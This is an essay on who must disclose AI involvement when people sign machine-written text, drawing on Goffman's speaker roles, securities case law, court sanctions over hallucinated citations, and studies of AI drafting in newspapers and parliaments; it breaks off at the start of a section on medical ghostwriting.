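# Where Disclosure Duties End When People Adopt Machine-Written Text

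## What does it mean to adopt machine-written text?

A disclosure duty, in AI writing, is an obligation to tell someone that an AI system helped produce a text. It can come from a statute, a court order, a journal's instructions or a newspaper's house rules, and it may be owed to an editor, a judge, a client or the public. These duties are recent, although politicians and executives have for generations signed texts written by ghostwriters, often without telling anyone. Chatbots, programs that answer typed requests in ordinary prose, now offer much the same service to everybody, and it is not obvious which habits from ghostwriting should carry over.

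Suppose a town's health director asks a chatbot for a 600-word column about a measles outbreak there. The director checks the vaccination figures, changes two sentences, and sends the column to the local newspaper under their own name. The newspaper prints it, and a parent reads it.

The text involves four parties. The provider supplies the AI system, the user (the director) prompts it and decides what to do with its text, the publisher is the newspaper, and the reader is the parent. Disclosure can happen at each handover. The provider can build a machine-readable mark into the text, which software can detect but a reader cannot see. The director can tell the editor. The newspaper can print a label, a notice of AI origin that people can read without tools. Each of these can happen without the others, so the parent may not know that AI was involved even if the director has been entirely frank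 with the editor.

The University of Maryland's *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* reports the results of running Pangram, a commercial AI detector, on 186,000 articles that 1,500 American papers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram flagged about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated, with a higher share in small local outlets. In three national papers, the researchers found AI text in 4.5% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of news articles. Most of those opinion pieces came from guest writers. Of 100 flagged articles that the team read by hand, five disclosed the AI use. Pangram's makers put its false-positive rate at 0.01%, which would account for about 19 of the 186,000 articles. Even a rate many times higher would not explain the 9%.

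### Adoption and Goffman's three roles

A person adopts a text by presenting it as their own statement, whoever or whatever drafted it. The director adopted the column by sending it to the newspaper under their own name, not by prompting the chatbot or checking the figures. If the director had introduced the same 600 words with "I asked a chatbot about measles and this came back", the words would have been a quotation. If the mayor had signed the column, the mayor would have adopted it, even though the director did all the prompting.

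The definition deliberately requires little. A person can adopt a text without reading it, or while saying openly that a chatbot drafted it. A note saying so at the foot of the director's column doesn't retract any of the advice. Stanley Druckenmiller, a billionaire investor, gave a real example in August 2026, after readers noticed that his *Wall Street Journal* column attacking the US Treasury secretary sounded machine-written. "My name is on the piece," he said, according to NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*. "It's my message."

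*Forms of Talk*, by the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981), provides terms that can describe the adoption of machine-written text. It argues that the word "speaker" covers three roles. The animator produces the sound, the author selects the sentiments and the words that express them, and the principal is the person whose position the words establish, "someone who is committed to what the words say". In casual conversation one person fills all three roles, so the single word usually causes no confusion. One of Goffman's exceptions is an interpreter at a speech, who voices words that the original speaker is committed to and that a third person may well have written. *Participation* (Goodwin, 2004) describes the principal as the party socially responsible for what is said, which is somewhat stronger than Goffman's wording.

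In these terms, to adopt a text is to become its principal without necessarily being its author. *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship* (O'Driscoll and McGreal, 2026) applies the scheme to AI-assisted writing and lets several parties share a role. In the case of the health column, the chatbot's interface, the director's email and the newspaper's website all animate the text. The chatbot and the director share the author's role, though the director wrote only two sentences. The director is the principal. The health department is too, in a way, because Goffman's principal always speaks in some capacity, and a parent who reads "keep your child at home" above the director's job title will take it as the town's advice.

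The newspaper can also take on the principal's role. O'Driscoll and McGreal's example is a lecture that the historian Rutger Bregman gave for the BBC in 2025. Bregman described a political figure as the most openly corrupt president in American history, and the BBC, on legal advice, cut the phrase from the broadcast. Bregman alone was committed to the words he spoke in the hall, but O'Driscoll and McGreal argue that the BBC shared the commitment to the edited version.

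One of O'Driscoll and McGreal's changes to Goffman fits the health column badly. They rename his author the "designer", who works out how to say something, and assign the ideas to the principal, who has something to say. That describes Druckenmiller well enough, since he already had a quarrel to write about and told NOTUS that he had rejected many of the AI's suggestions. The director started with a topic and a word count. The chatbot's output determined whether the column opened with school closures or the free clinic, and whether its tone was scolding or reassuring. Goffman had assigned these choices, the "sentiments", to the author. The director adopted the column's position by reading it and agreeing. O'Driscoll and McGreal partly concede the point when they call their model a simplification, since people often find out what they think by writing it down. Still, Goffman's scheme allows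 a person to become a principal after the text is written, as people often do when they sign petitions.

### Responsibility, credit and disclosure

An editor who learns how the column was written is likely to ask, "Did you use AI?" Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, argues that this is a poor question to rely on because it treats very different kinds of help as the same. The question also conflates responsibility, credit and disclosure. Responsibility is being answerable for a text's truth and consequences, which includes correcting the column if it gives the wrong age for a second dose. Credit is what the director deserves for a clear and useful column. Disclosure concerns whether the director, or anyone else in the chain, must tell somebody how the column was written. Even if the director is fully answerable for the column and deserves little praise for writing it, whether anyone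 must tell the parent is still an open question.

There is good evidence that people separate responsibility from credit. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues gave a short story to 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore in 2023. A character called Robin publishes a blog post after quickly skimming it. In some versions Robin wrote the post by hand, and in others Robin typed a few short prompts into a chatbot. The post turns out either to help many people or to spread harmful disinformation, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100. Using an ordinary chatbot lowered Robin's credit by about 25 points in the United States, 19 in the United Kingdom and 12 in China. A programming error spoiled the handwritten condition in Singapore. Using the chatbot did not reduce blame anywhere, and British participants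 blamed Robin about 11 points more. When the chatbot had been trained further on Robin's own earlier writing, credit returned to roughly the handwritten level, as though people were giving Robin credit for effort already spent.

Some of the same researchers had predicted this pattern on philosophical grounds, and Philosophical Disquisitions' *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* (2023) gives the reasoning. People can earn blame just by being careless, which is as easy with a chatbot as without one. Credit takes effort, talent or sacrifice, and a chatbot reduces the need for all of them. The experiment cannot settle anything about disclosure, though, because the story told every participant how Robin had produced the post.

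*What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) sets a stricter standard for credit than the public's. It requires that an author's own reasons shape a work as it develops, and that the author can reject the direction the system offers and steer elsewhere. Having the final say over the result is not enough. By that standard, the director is hardly the column's author. Checking the vaccination figures was probably the most valuable work anyone did on the column, but it was the work of a principal rather than an author.

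Ye is concerned with responsibility, and holds that owning a judgment means understanding it, endorsing it and answering for its consequences. Ye compares two scientists who review a paper for a journal or conference. One forms a view of the paper and has a chatbot tidy the prose. The other submits a chatbot's objections without being able to defend them if challenged. Both must answer yes to "Did you use AI?", so their answers don't show the only difference that matters to the paper's authors. Ye also cites Chinese journalists who used AI for drafting and editing and kept quiet about it because they feared colleagues would think them lazy. Ye concludes that disclosure rules alone reveal little about who stands behind a text. That seems right, but readers may want the information for other reasons.

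Readers do seem to want disclosure for reasons other than credit. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) asked 727 people to judge imagined cases as either a reader or a writer. Readers thought disclosure more necessary than writers did. People saw more need for it when the writer could not have done without the AI's contribution, and when much of the AI text went straight into the final version. The writer's effort made no significant difference, which is odd if disclosure is mainly about credit. When the writer had let the AI take the lead, readers thought disclosure more necessary and writers thought it less so. The health column, with its short prompt and two altered sentences, is a case of this kind.

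### From spelling correction to publishing unread

"AI help" can mean almost anything, so it is worth setting the main kinds in rough order, from least to most.

- Spelling correction: the director types the whole column, and software turns "measels" into "measles".
- Polishing: Hucko, Prauseová and colleagues, in *Pregnancy outcome documentation in low-resource settings*, declare that they used two chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude, to polish tone and clarity, and that they take full responsibility for the article.
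- Translation: the director writes in English, and a chatbot produces the version for the newspaper's Spanish page.
- Rewriting: in August 2026 the Harvard professor Ricardo Hausmann published a *Financial Times* column that AI had condensed from a longer draft.
- Drafting from notes: the director pastes in the week's case counts, the clinic's opening hours and the mistakes that parents keep making on the phone, and asks for a column built from them.
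- Drafting from a one-line prompt: the health column as it actually came about.
- Publishing unread: the director forwards whatever comes back without opening it. Robin, who at least skimmed, is one short step away.

The order of the list is imperfect. Translation comes early because the ideas remain the director's, but a director who reads no Spanish cannot check the result. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) argues that no single scale can work and proposes separate ones. Form records what AI did to existing wording, from nothing, through spelling and grammar, to restructuring the whole. Generation records how the text was produced, whether by hand, with autocomplete, from a simple or detailed prompt, through a long conversation, or through an automated pipeline. Evaluation ranges from no review to independent checking by several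 people. The health column and its unread version have the same generation level, a simple prompt. They differ only in evaluation, where the unread version scores zero and the director's falls between partial and full human review, depending on how carefully the director read the parts without numbers. A rule has to consider who checked a text, not just how it began, to treat the two columns differently. EU law also distinguishes between editing a person's text and generating one.

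Even Xexéo's three basic scales can miss help with ideas. Suppose the director asks the chatbot what angle to take, likes the answer, and then writes every word of the column by hand. The column contains no machine-written text, but the chatbot may have influenced it more than any polishing would. Xexéo adds another scale, for the purpose of the AI use, to catch such cases. Aldawsari (2026) complains in *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* that the yes-or-no statements several journals use do not separate light language help from uses that reshape a manuscript.

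Outsiders also can't reliably tell which kind of help a text received. Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, ran a month of guest columns from three leading American papers through Pangram, which labelled 10 of 310 as at least 80% AI and another 40 as partly AI. One of the 10, by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, scored 100%. Schnell said the essay came from his own thinking, and that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. Either he understated ChatGPT's role or the detector scores heavy polishing as if it were wholesale drafting. Only Schnell is well placed to know which, and most disclosure rules depend on the writer's word for the same reason.

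The question is at which point on the chain, and for which kinds of help, the duty to disclose stops. Practice in August 2026 was inconsistent. The *Financial Times*, whose code bans AI from the writing process, put a note above Hausmann's column, for which AI had shortened an existing draft. Druckenmiller cheerfully admitted to using AI much more heavily for his column. *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* (Nover, 2026) reported that the *Journal* did not tell readers about the AI use when it published the piece, and added no note after he confirmed it. *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (Axios, 2026) pointed out that plenty of billionaires already use ghostwriters for such pieces.

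Paul Gigot, who edits the *Journal*'s opinion pages, said that what counts is whether a piece carries the contributor's original argument and whether the contributor has the standing to make it. Editors can use that test to decide what to print, but not what to tell readers. The health director has the standing to write about measles, and although the column's argument is less clearly original, few parents need it to be.

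## Who answers for the text once a person has signed it?

If the measles column gives the wrong age for a second dose, parents will ring the health director, not the chatbot, and few people would find that unfair. The reasons are less obvious, though, because courts and philosophers tend to look past the signature to the person who controlled the text. That person is harder to identify when an assistant drafts the text, a manager signs it and somebody else sends it.

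### Speaking through someone else

The nearest familiar case is the spokesperson. In *Proxy Assertion*, the philosopher Kirk Ludwig explains that when someone authorises a spokesperson, what the spokesperson says commits that person (the "principal", a word Ludwig takes from Goffman) as if he had said it himself. In the same way, someone with a power of attorney can sell a house while its owner is abroad. The spokesperson doesn't have to believe what he says. If a spokesman for Richard Nixon passed on a denial that both men knew to be false, Ludwig holds Nixon responsible for the lie.

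Nixon's spokesperson can speak for him only if reporters know what a spokesperson is and that this one speaks for Nixon. A chatbot that answers customers on an airline's website can meet the same condition. The chatbot behind the measles column can't, because the parent who reads the column doesn't know the chatbot exists. So the director is the one who spoke, in words that a machine supplied, and it would be a mistake to say that the chatbot spoke for the director. On Ludwig's account, anyone who asserts something entitles the audience to rely on it and to complain if the speaker turns out not to believe it. By signing the column, the director entitles the parent to do both, whoever composed the sentences.

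The director has a weaker excuse than a politician whose spokesperson misspeaks. Ludwig allows a principal to disavow details that a spokesperson improvised. Nobody took the Trump administration to be committed to Sean Spicer's remark in 2017 that even Hitler had not sunk to using chemical weapons. But a principal who hears of such a remark and lets it stand will often count as having endorsed it. The director had all 600 words on a screen before anyone else saw them and sent them on, so "I only asked for something about measles" is no excuse. It might be a partial excuse for someone whose software sends messages automatically, because that person never gets the chance to object.

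Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, approaches the question by examining machines that produce speech, a decade before chatbots became common. His examples are programs such as route planners, which can produce driving directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that perhaps no human has ever considered. He splits the author's role between the machine, which provides the message's content and form, and a person or company, the source of its force as a claim or promise that people can hold someone to. He thinks it absurd to hold the computer accountable, because a machine cannot vouch for its own reliability.

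Nickel also allows for cases in which nobody is responsible. An airline whose ticketing system overlooked a price rise might argue that the sales don't bind it, because they never reflected its intentions. His analogy leaves some room for this. Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy flour, and Bart answers for the purchase "so long as Lisa did her job adequately". Chatbots don't always do the job adequately, and a user could object that they never asked for an invented statistic. Nickel's remedy is for law or convention to assign the responsibility to someone. Adoption is a fairly robust convention of this kind, because the director accepts responsibility for the column's contents by signing it.

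### The speechwriter in *Janus* and the email in *Lorenzo*

American securities law has had to decide who "makes" a statement when several people contribute to it. Rule 10b-5, the main federal ban on securities fraud, forbids anyone to make an untrue statement of a material fact. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders*, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the maker is whoever has "ultimate authority" over the statement, meaning power over its content and whether and how it goes out. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Limits the Meaning of "Making" a Statement Under Rule 10b-5* (2011) adds that the definition excludes a person who merely prepares or publishes a statement for someone else.

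The dispute concerned mutual fund prospectuses drafted by lawyers at Janus Capital Management, the investment adviser that ran the funds day to day. The prospectuses allegedly misled investors about whether the funds tolerated a kind of rapid trading that favoured large customers. But they went out in the name of a separate legal entity, Janus Investment Fund, whose trustees reviewed them with their own lawyers. The fund, not the adviser, was therefore the maker. The majority compared the adviser to a speechwriter, since the speaker controls what is said and takes the credit or blame for it, however much the writer drafts. Langevoort, in *Lies Without Liars*, traces the comparison to the adviser's own brief and reports that Justice Scalia kept returning to it at oral argument.

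By this test, the director made the measles column, because the director decided what stayed in it and whether it went to the newspaper. The chatbot decided neither, so it has a weaker claim to authorship than a speechwriter, who can at least refuse to hand over a draft.

Langevoort's objection to *Janus* is more troubling for AI than it was for mutual funds. Suppose a speechwriter slips a deliberate falsehood into a speech and the speaker doesn't suspect it. The speaker lacks the intent to deceive that Rule 10b-5 requires (though recklessness can also suffice). The writer has the intent but isn't the statement's maker, so nobody is liable under the rule for the lie. With a human speechwriter, this outcome requires a rogue employee, but with a chatbot an ordinary error and an inattentive user are enough, because there may be no one who intends to deceive. A law that requires reasonable care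 will catch more of these errors than one that punishes only deliberate falsehood.

Justice Breyer would have defined the maker of a statement more loosely. His dissent, quoted in the Federalist Society's summary of the case, argued that a management company, trustees and individual officers might make a statement "separately or together". That fits the health column fairly well, since the director and the health department both stand behind the advice.

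In 2019 Breyer wrote the majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lorenzo v. SEC*, which concerned a person who passed on someone else's words. Francis Lorenzo ran investment banking at a small brokerage. In October 2009 he learned that a client, Waste2Energy, had written off intellectual property it had valued at more than $10 million and had total assets of $370,552. Shortly afterwards he emailed two prospective investors that the company had $10 million in "confirmed assets". His boss had supplied the text. Lorenzo pasted it in, signed with his own name and title, and invited the recipients to call him with questions.

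The appeals court held that Lorenzo had not made the statements, because he had sent his boss's words on his boss's orders. The Supreme Court took that as given but still upheld his liability under the parts of the rule that forbid fraudulent schemes and practices, because he had sent investors a figure he knew was false. Justice Breyer distinguished him from a mailroom clerk, for whom liability would usually be inappropriate. The Securities and Exchange Commission had fined Lorenzo $15,000 and barred him from the industry for life. Justice Thomas, dissenting, objected that the decision erased the distinction *Janus* had drawn.

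Lorenzo was not the maker of the emails, even though his name was on them. Both emails also stated that he was writing at his boss's request, which weakens the signature somewhat. The judges looked for authority over the text and, failing that, for knowledge that it was false. An assistant who pastes the chatbot's column into an email for the director would escape liability, as a mailroom clerk does, unless the assistant knew that the vaccination figures were wrong. Neither decision governs newspaper columns, but the reasoning carries over fairly easily and helps with cases in which several people handle an AI draft.

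### Invented citations

Courts have much more experience with lawyers, who must check what they sign. Under the federal rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies having made a reasonable inquiry into its legal claims. Chatbots can "hallucinate", or produce false material that looks genuine, and they are good at imitating legal citations.

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. One lawyer, Steven Schwartz, did the research with ChatGPT, and a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without checking the cases in it. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such decisions, lists ten fabricated cases. On 22 June 2023 a federal judge in New York ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he faulted the lawyers for not checking the cases and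 for continuing to defend them after the court questioned whether they existed. He sanctioned LoDuca even though LoDuca hadn't known that Schwartz had used ChatGPT.

The database tripled in size in under ten months. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that it held 712 decisions worldwide at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026, it held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a vendor that analysed the data. Some of the increase may reflect better searching, and a count of rulings can't give the error rate per filing. Still, after three years of publicity about *Mata*, lawyers had had time to learn to check that the cases they cite exist.

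A person who signs text produced by specialist software still needs to check it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers from legal research tools that look up real documents before responding.

Penalties in recent cases vary widely. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over a murder appeal in which ChatGPT had invented police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Law Times's *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports that a Canadian lawyer had to pay the Law Society of Ontario $31,150 in costs, which an expert said was the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal. A federal judge in New York ended a case as a sanction, then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly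 $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

The Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland attorney on 24 November 2026. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that the attorney had been dishonest about citing four hallucinated cases in a lawsuit against the city. The suspension should not be read as the usual penalty for four fake citations, because the attorney also owed more than $647,000 in judgments for neglecting clients, incompetent work and false statements to courts.

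In both *Mata* and the Ohio case, the lawyers made things worse by what they told the court afterwards. Depending on the court, a lawyer may not have to volunteer that a chatbot did the research. But signing the text doesn't end the duty to answer honestly, and a lawyer who lies about the chatbot when a judge asks has certainly broken a rule.

### What the drafter must tell the signer

LoDuca's position in *Mata* is common. Managers sign what their staff write, ministers sign what officials write, and any of those drafts may now have come from a chatbot. The signer is answerable either way, but a signer who doesn't know about the AI may check for the wrong things. A manager reading a junior colleague's memo looks for weak arguments and missing facts, but wouldn't normally suspect that a quoted judgment doesn't exist, because junior colleagues seldom make them up.

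A Delaware magistrate judge ruled on a chain of three lawyers behind a brief containing false AI citations. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that all three had broken professional conduct rules, but that the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. Although he was responsible, the judge still considered what he had had the chance to find out.

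Lawyers owe clients information for additional reasons. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) doesn't require American lawyers to tell clients about every use of generative AI, but they must tell a client who asks. They need informed consent before putting a client's confidential information into a tool that learns from its inputs, and a standard paragraph in the engagement letter isn't enough. They must also tell the client if the AI's output will influence a significant decision, such as an estimate of how a lawsuit will turn out. The opinion's reasoning is that a client would want to know whether the lawyer is exercising independent judgment or deferring to a machine. Under the opinion, a lawyer who bills by the hour and spends fifteen minutes prompting a tool to draft a pleading can charge for those fifteen minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft, but not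 for the time the drafting would have taken without the tool.

In 2025 Deloitte Australia delivered a report, for about A$440,000, to the Australian government's employment department on the computer system that penalises jobseekers. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. That October Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed for the first time that the firm had used a GPT-4o model from OpenAI. Deloitte also agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's recommendations still stood.

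The refund followed the errors, and it is hard to say whether the department would have got anything back if every reference had been real. Even then, by the logic of Opinion 512, it should have been told about the AI, because it was paying expert rates for the judgment of experts. The model ran on the department's own cloud account, so some of its officials may well have known, but telling one person in a client organisation isn't the same as telling whoever has to rely on the report.

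I think the assistant's duty to the director has the same basis, and that whoever drafts with AI should tell the person who is about to sign.

An assistant who tells the director "the chatbot wrote the part about the free clinic and I haven't checked the opening hours" has identified exactly what to check. Labeling the draft "AI-assisted" would be much less useful. Before publication, the director can use this information to correct a mistake, but afterward it can only help with an apology.

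### Full blame, reduced credit

The *Janus* majority assumed that a speaker gets both the credit and the blame. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues hold that AI users deserve full blame but reduced credit, and respondents to the survey about Robin's blog post broadly judged the same way.

But in every version of the story, Robin only skimmed the post, so the survey measured how people judge a careless publisher. Suppose instead that the director checks each vaccination figure against the state's records, and the records are wrong. The case for full blame rested on carelessness, and this director was not careless. The director would still have to correct the column, but it is hard to see what the blame would be for. The claim holds up better if "full" means that signers are blamed no less than if they had written the words themselves. The judges in the citation cases did roughly this. They did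 not accept ChatGPT's involvement as an excuse, and they varied the penalty according to what each lawyer knew, checked and admitted.

Blaming one person also doesn't reduce the blame on others. The regulator pursued Lorenzo, his boss and the firm. When a human ghostwriter invents a quotation, the signer can fire the ghostwriter, and the public may think worse of both. A chatbot has no job or reputation to lose, so apart from whatever its provider may owe, the signer alone answers for the error and could end up with more blame than someone who hired a bad ghostwriter.

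Whether signers deserve credit depends on what the credit is for. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer loses the fee for drafting but keeps the fee for review. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) offers a way to apply the same distinction to scholarship. Routine delegation, such as formatting or language editing, leaves the author's judgment alone. Delegation becomes cognitive when the AI's output is a basis for deciding what to claim or which evidence counts. Asking a chatbot for a pool of references is still routine if the researcher assesses each one and doesn't treat the list as complete. Mirończuk also permits cognitive delegation if the author can still understand, justify and defend the resulting claims. A director who could explain why the column opens with school closures would deserve some credit for that choice, even though the chatbot made it first, but would still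 lose credit for the prose.

What looks like reduced credit may partly be distrust. Mirończuk describes an experiment by Niszczota and Conway (2023) in which 402 Americans judged researchers who delegated part of their work. They thought it less morally acceptable to delegate to a language model than to a PhD student, and expected less accurate results. The participants weren't told whether the researcher checked the output, so they were rating the researcher lower before there was any error or merit to judge.

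### Why disclosure is still open

Holding the signer responsible mostly helps after something has gone wrong. In the citation cases it works fairly well, because anyone with access to a legal database can confirm that a case doesn't exist. Even so, the lawyers who uncovered the New York citations had to spend time on it first, and the judge remarked that their opponent gave them the "runaround" when they tried to collect. A parent reading a column about measles has no opposing lawyer to check it for them. If the column plays down a risk, or doesn't say which children shouldn't have the vaccine, the parent may never find out, and the director's willingness to answer for the mistake won't help much. Some readers would reasonably want to know about the AI beforehand, so that they can decide how far to rely on the text.

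A forum post, *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, gives another reason. It argues that people take one another's statements as assertions, made by a speaker who will respond to new evidence and resolve contradictions. Someone who passes on text without being able to do that gives listeners less than they think they are getting. This is a strong argument against publishing unread text, even for a signer who would gladly accept the blame for every error. It is much weaker against the director who checked the column and could discuss it with any parent who rang.

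Mirończuk argues that a statement of AI use records an activity and cannot by itself establish that the author can defend the claims. An author who can defend every claim may also have told nobody about the AI. UNC Law Library reports a 2026 change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. A lawyer can comply with that rule without mentioning AI, whereas some other courts have ordered lawyers to declare its use. Both kinds of rule leave the same lawyer responsible. Similarly, in the speechwriter example in *Janus*, the speaker is the maker of the speech whether or not anyone in the audience knows that the speechwriter exists.

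## Why is hidden ghostwriting accepted in speeches but not in medical papers?

A minister can read out a speechwriter's words without telling the audience, but medical editors are likely to call it a scandal if a professor signs a drug company's draft. Both have adopted the text and are responsible for it, so adoption can't explain why only the minister may keep the writer hidden. Lawyers have had similar arguments about court filings they write for people who represent themselves, and teachers have had them about essays that students buy. All four practices are older than chatbots, so people have had time to work out what they object to.

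### Speeches

Few listeners think a president writes the State of the Union address alone. Speechwriters usually stay anonymous, and many would like the speaker to deliver their words unchanged. Pro Rhetoric's *From “Oratorical Inflation” … to Rhetorical Recession?* quotes a Washington speechwriter who complained that Stewart Udall, interior secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, would deliver a line or two of the script and improvise the rest. The speechwriters preferred someone who would "stand up there and read it like a man".

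In a 1961 article, *Ethics of Ghostwritten Speeches*, the American speech scholar Ernest Bormann objected to hidden ghostwriting. He argued that audiences use a speech to judge the speaker as well as the proposal. If a candidate's speech is witty and well informed, voters conclude that the candidate is too, and they are wrong if a hired writer supplied the wit and the information. Bormann accepted advisers commenting on a draft, but he thought it became deceit when collaborators gave the speech qualities of mind that the speaker lacked.

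The usual defence of ghostwritten speeches is that listeners already know about the practice. An audience that assumes a speechwriter was involved won't treat a good joke as proof of the speaker's humour, and it mostly came to hear what the speaker will do. A finance minister's promise not to raise fuel duty binds the minister whoever wrote it, much as the spokesperson in Ludwig's example binds the person who sent him. This defence works well for speeches that announce policy, but less well for a eulogy, an apology or a newcomer's first big speech, where the audience is listening for what the speaker thinks or feels.

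Listeners may not discount as thoroughly as the defence requires, either. Bruss (2011), in *Ghosting Authenticity*, examined characterisation in corporate speechwriting, the craft of making a script sound like the executive who will read it. If audiences credited every speech to an anonymous professional, companies would have less reason to pay for that. (A script in somebody else's voice is also hard to deliver, so the point isn't conclusive.)

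*Ghostwritten speeches*, a 1987 article, criticized speech scholars for concentrating on the ethics of ghostwriting and proposed also studying it as a process and a relationship. The relationship has some bearing on the ethics. Compton, writing for teachers of speech, suggests comparing the ghostwriter to a consultant, among other things. A consultant advises someone who remains in charge. A speechwriter who has worked for a minister for years knows what the minister would say and can ask when unsure, whereas a chatbot given a one-line prompt has to fill the gaps with something plausible.

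### Politicians who use chatbots

On 9 June 2026, about 20 minutes into a speech to New Brunswick's Legislative Assembly in Canada, Progressive Conservative member Bill Oliver read out the words "a more natural, flowing version of that section". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1607* (2026) lists a second stray passage six minutes later, while Israel National News' *Canadian politician reads AI prompts during legislative speech* (2026) reports three. The wording is what a chatbot typically prints above a revised draft, though news reports called these lines prompts.

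The clip spread on Reddit and elsewhere in late July. Ali (2026) described the ridicule in *Canadian MLA uses AI very unintelligently, goes viral*, under a headline that included "Get this fossil out". Oliver confirmed using AI to prepare the speech, according to CBC's *MLA under scrutiny after reading AI-written speech in New Brunswick Legislature* (2026).

The mockery of Oliver is weak evidence that voters object to AI drafting. In April 2024, Joe Biden was mocked for reading the word "pause" off a teleprompter, and hardly anyone concluded that presidents should give up speechwriters. Oliver had shown that he wasn't following his own speech. A politician with a human speechwriter can be just as inattentive, though the script is less likely to reveal it.

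Rob Ashton's case is more informative. In January 2026 Ashton, a candidate to lead Canada's left-wing New Democratic Party, invited questions in an "Ask Me Anything" session on Reddit, and replies appeared under his username. The next day a user pointed out that some were clearly AI-written. Ashton apologised and blamed an "overwhelming number of questions", according to Unpublished's *NDP leadership candidate apologizes for using AI to respond to Reddit questions* (2026). He had announced beforehand that he would answer together with his campaign team, so users had reason to expect help from staff, but they complained about the chatbot. One of them said AI had already affected their job opportunities, so this audience was unlikely to welcome AI-written replies.

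In an "Ask Me Anything" session, a candidate also offers their own attention, which they don't do in a set speech. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) argues that people implicitly expect authenticity and accountability in political persuasion, and that handing it to a machine disrupts those expectations. It cites research by Jungherr and colleagues in which people largely saw AI in campaign outreach as breaking a norm. A reply to a named voter is closer to campaign outreach than to a speech in parliament.

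British MPs disagree about using ChatGPT to write speeches. One Labour MP told PoliticsHome that many colleagues use it for letters and speeches, and that his team plays "ChatGPT Bingo" to spot them, with the opening "I rise to speak" a favourite clue. PoliticsHome counted 601 uses of the phrase in Parliament in roughly the first eight months of 2025, against 227 in the same period of 2023. It found only 131 in 2024, but an election interrupted Parliament that summer. The election also brought in hundreds of new MPs, some of whom may simply like the phrase. Windows Central's *British politicians are apparently using ChatGPT to write their speeches* reports that a Conservative MP thinks the use of ChatGPT is making the House of Commons "absurd".

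*Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) has firmer numbers, but for written texts rather than speeches. The researchers took 1,400 British statements and 1,400 Swedish motions from before the chatbot era, had an AI model summarise each one, and had models write new versions from the summaries. They then trained a classifier to tell the originals from the AI-written versions, and ran it on texts from 2021 onward.

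In the first four months of 2026, the classifier flagged at least one paragraph in 15.5% of the British statements, up from 2.4% in 2021. Because ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, that earlier figure is in effect the error rate. In Sweden the share rose from 1.0% in the 2021–22 session to 9.4% in 2025–26. When the classifier judged each text as a whole, it made almost no errors and flagged 2.1% of the latest British texts and 6.5% of the Swedish ones. The researchers also searched every text for chatbot names and related words, read the matches, and found no text that disclosed AI use.

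Suvanto and colleagues call this an egregious violation of official guidelines, though they note that none of the guidelines is binding. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, for instance, asks parliaments to label AI-assisted documents with the tool and version. But the British texts are written statements, which ministers make and officials commonly draft, and nobody labels the officials' work. Using a chatbot to write a paragraph of such a statement replaces one hidden writer with another, so the usual defence of speechwriting covers it fairly well if somebody checked the paragraph.

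Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* (2026), a summary of the study, cites a British survey in which only 4% of people said they would trust AI to make government decisions. This is a weak argument against using AI to draft speeches unless the draft affects what the politician decides to say.

Decker, in *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, ran the Congressional Record and all bills from the last two Congresses through Pangram, the detector used in the newspaper study. AI use spread largely as staff moved between offices. The speeches Pangram flagged were substantially more socially progressive than others, even after Decker controlled for the legislator's own ideology, though the bills that legislators proposed were no different. Perhaps the chatbots lean that way, or perhaps the staff who like chatbots are more progressive than their bosses. Either way, the speaker seems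 to be taking on some of the position along with the wording, while the defence of speechwriting assumes that the position was already the speaker's.

### Medical papers

Readers of a medical article expect the named academics to have done the work and written it up from their own expertise, as *PLoS Medicine*'s editors wrote in *Ghostwriting* (2009). McHenry (2010), in *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, treats academic authorship as an assertion of intellectual responsibility. A doctor who reads a review of a drug takes it as evidence that an independent expert examined the research and reached the review's conclusion. Court documents show that in several cases the drug company had settled on the conclusion before it chose the expert.

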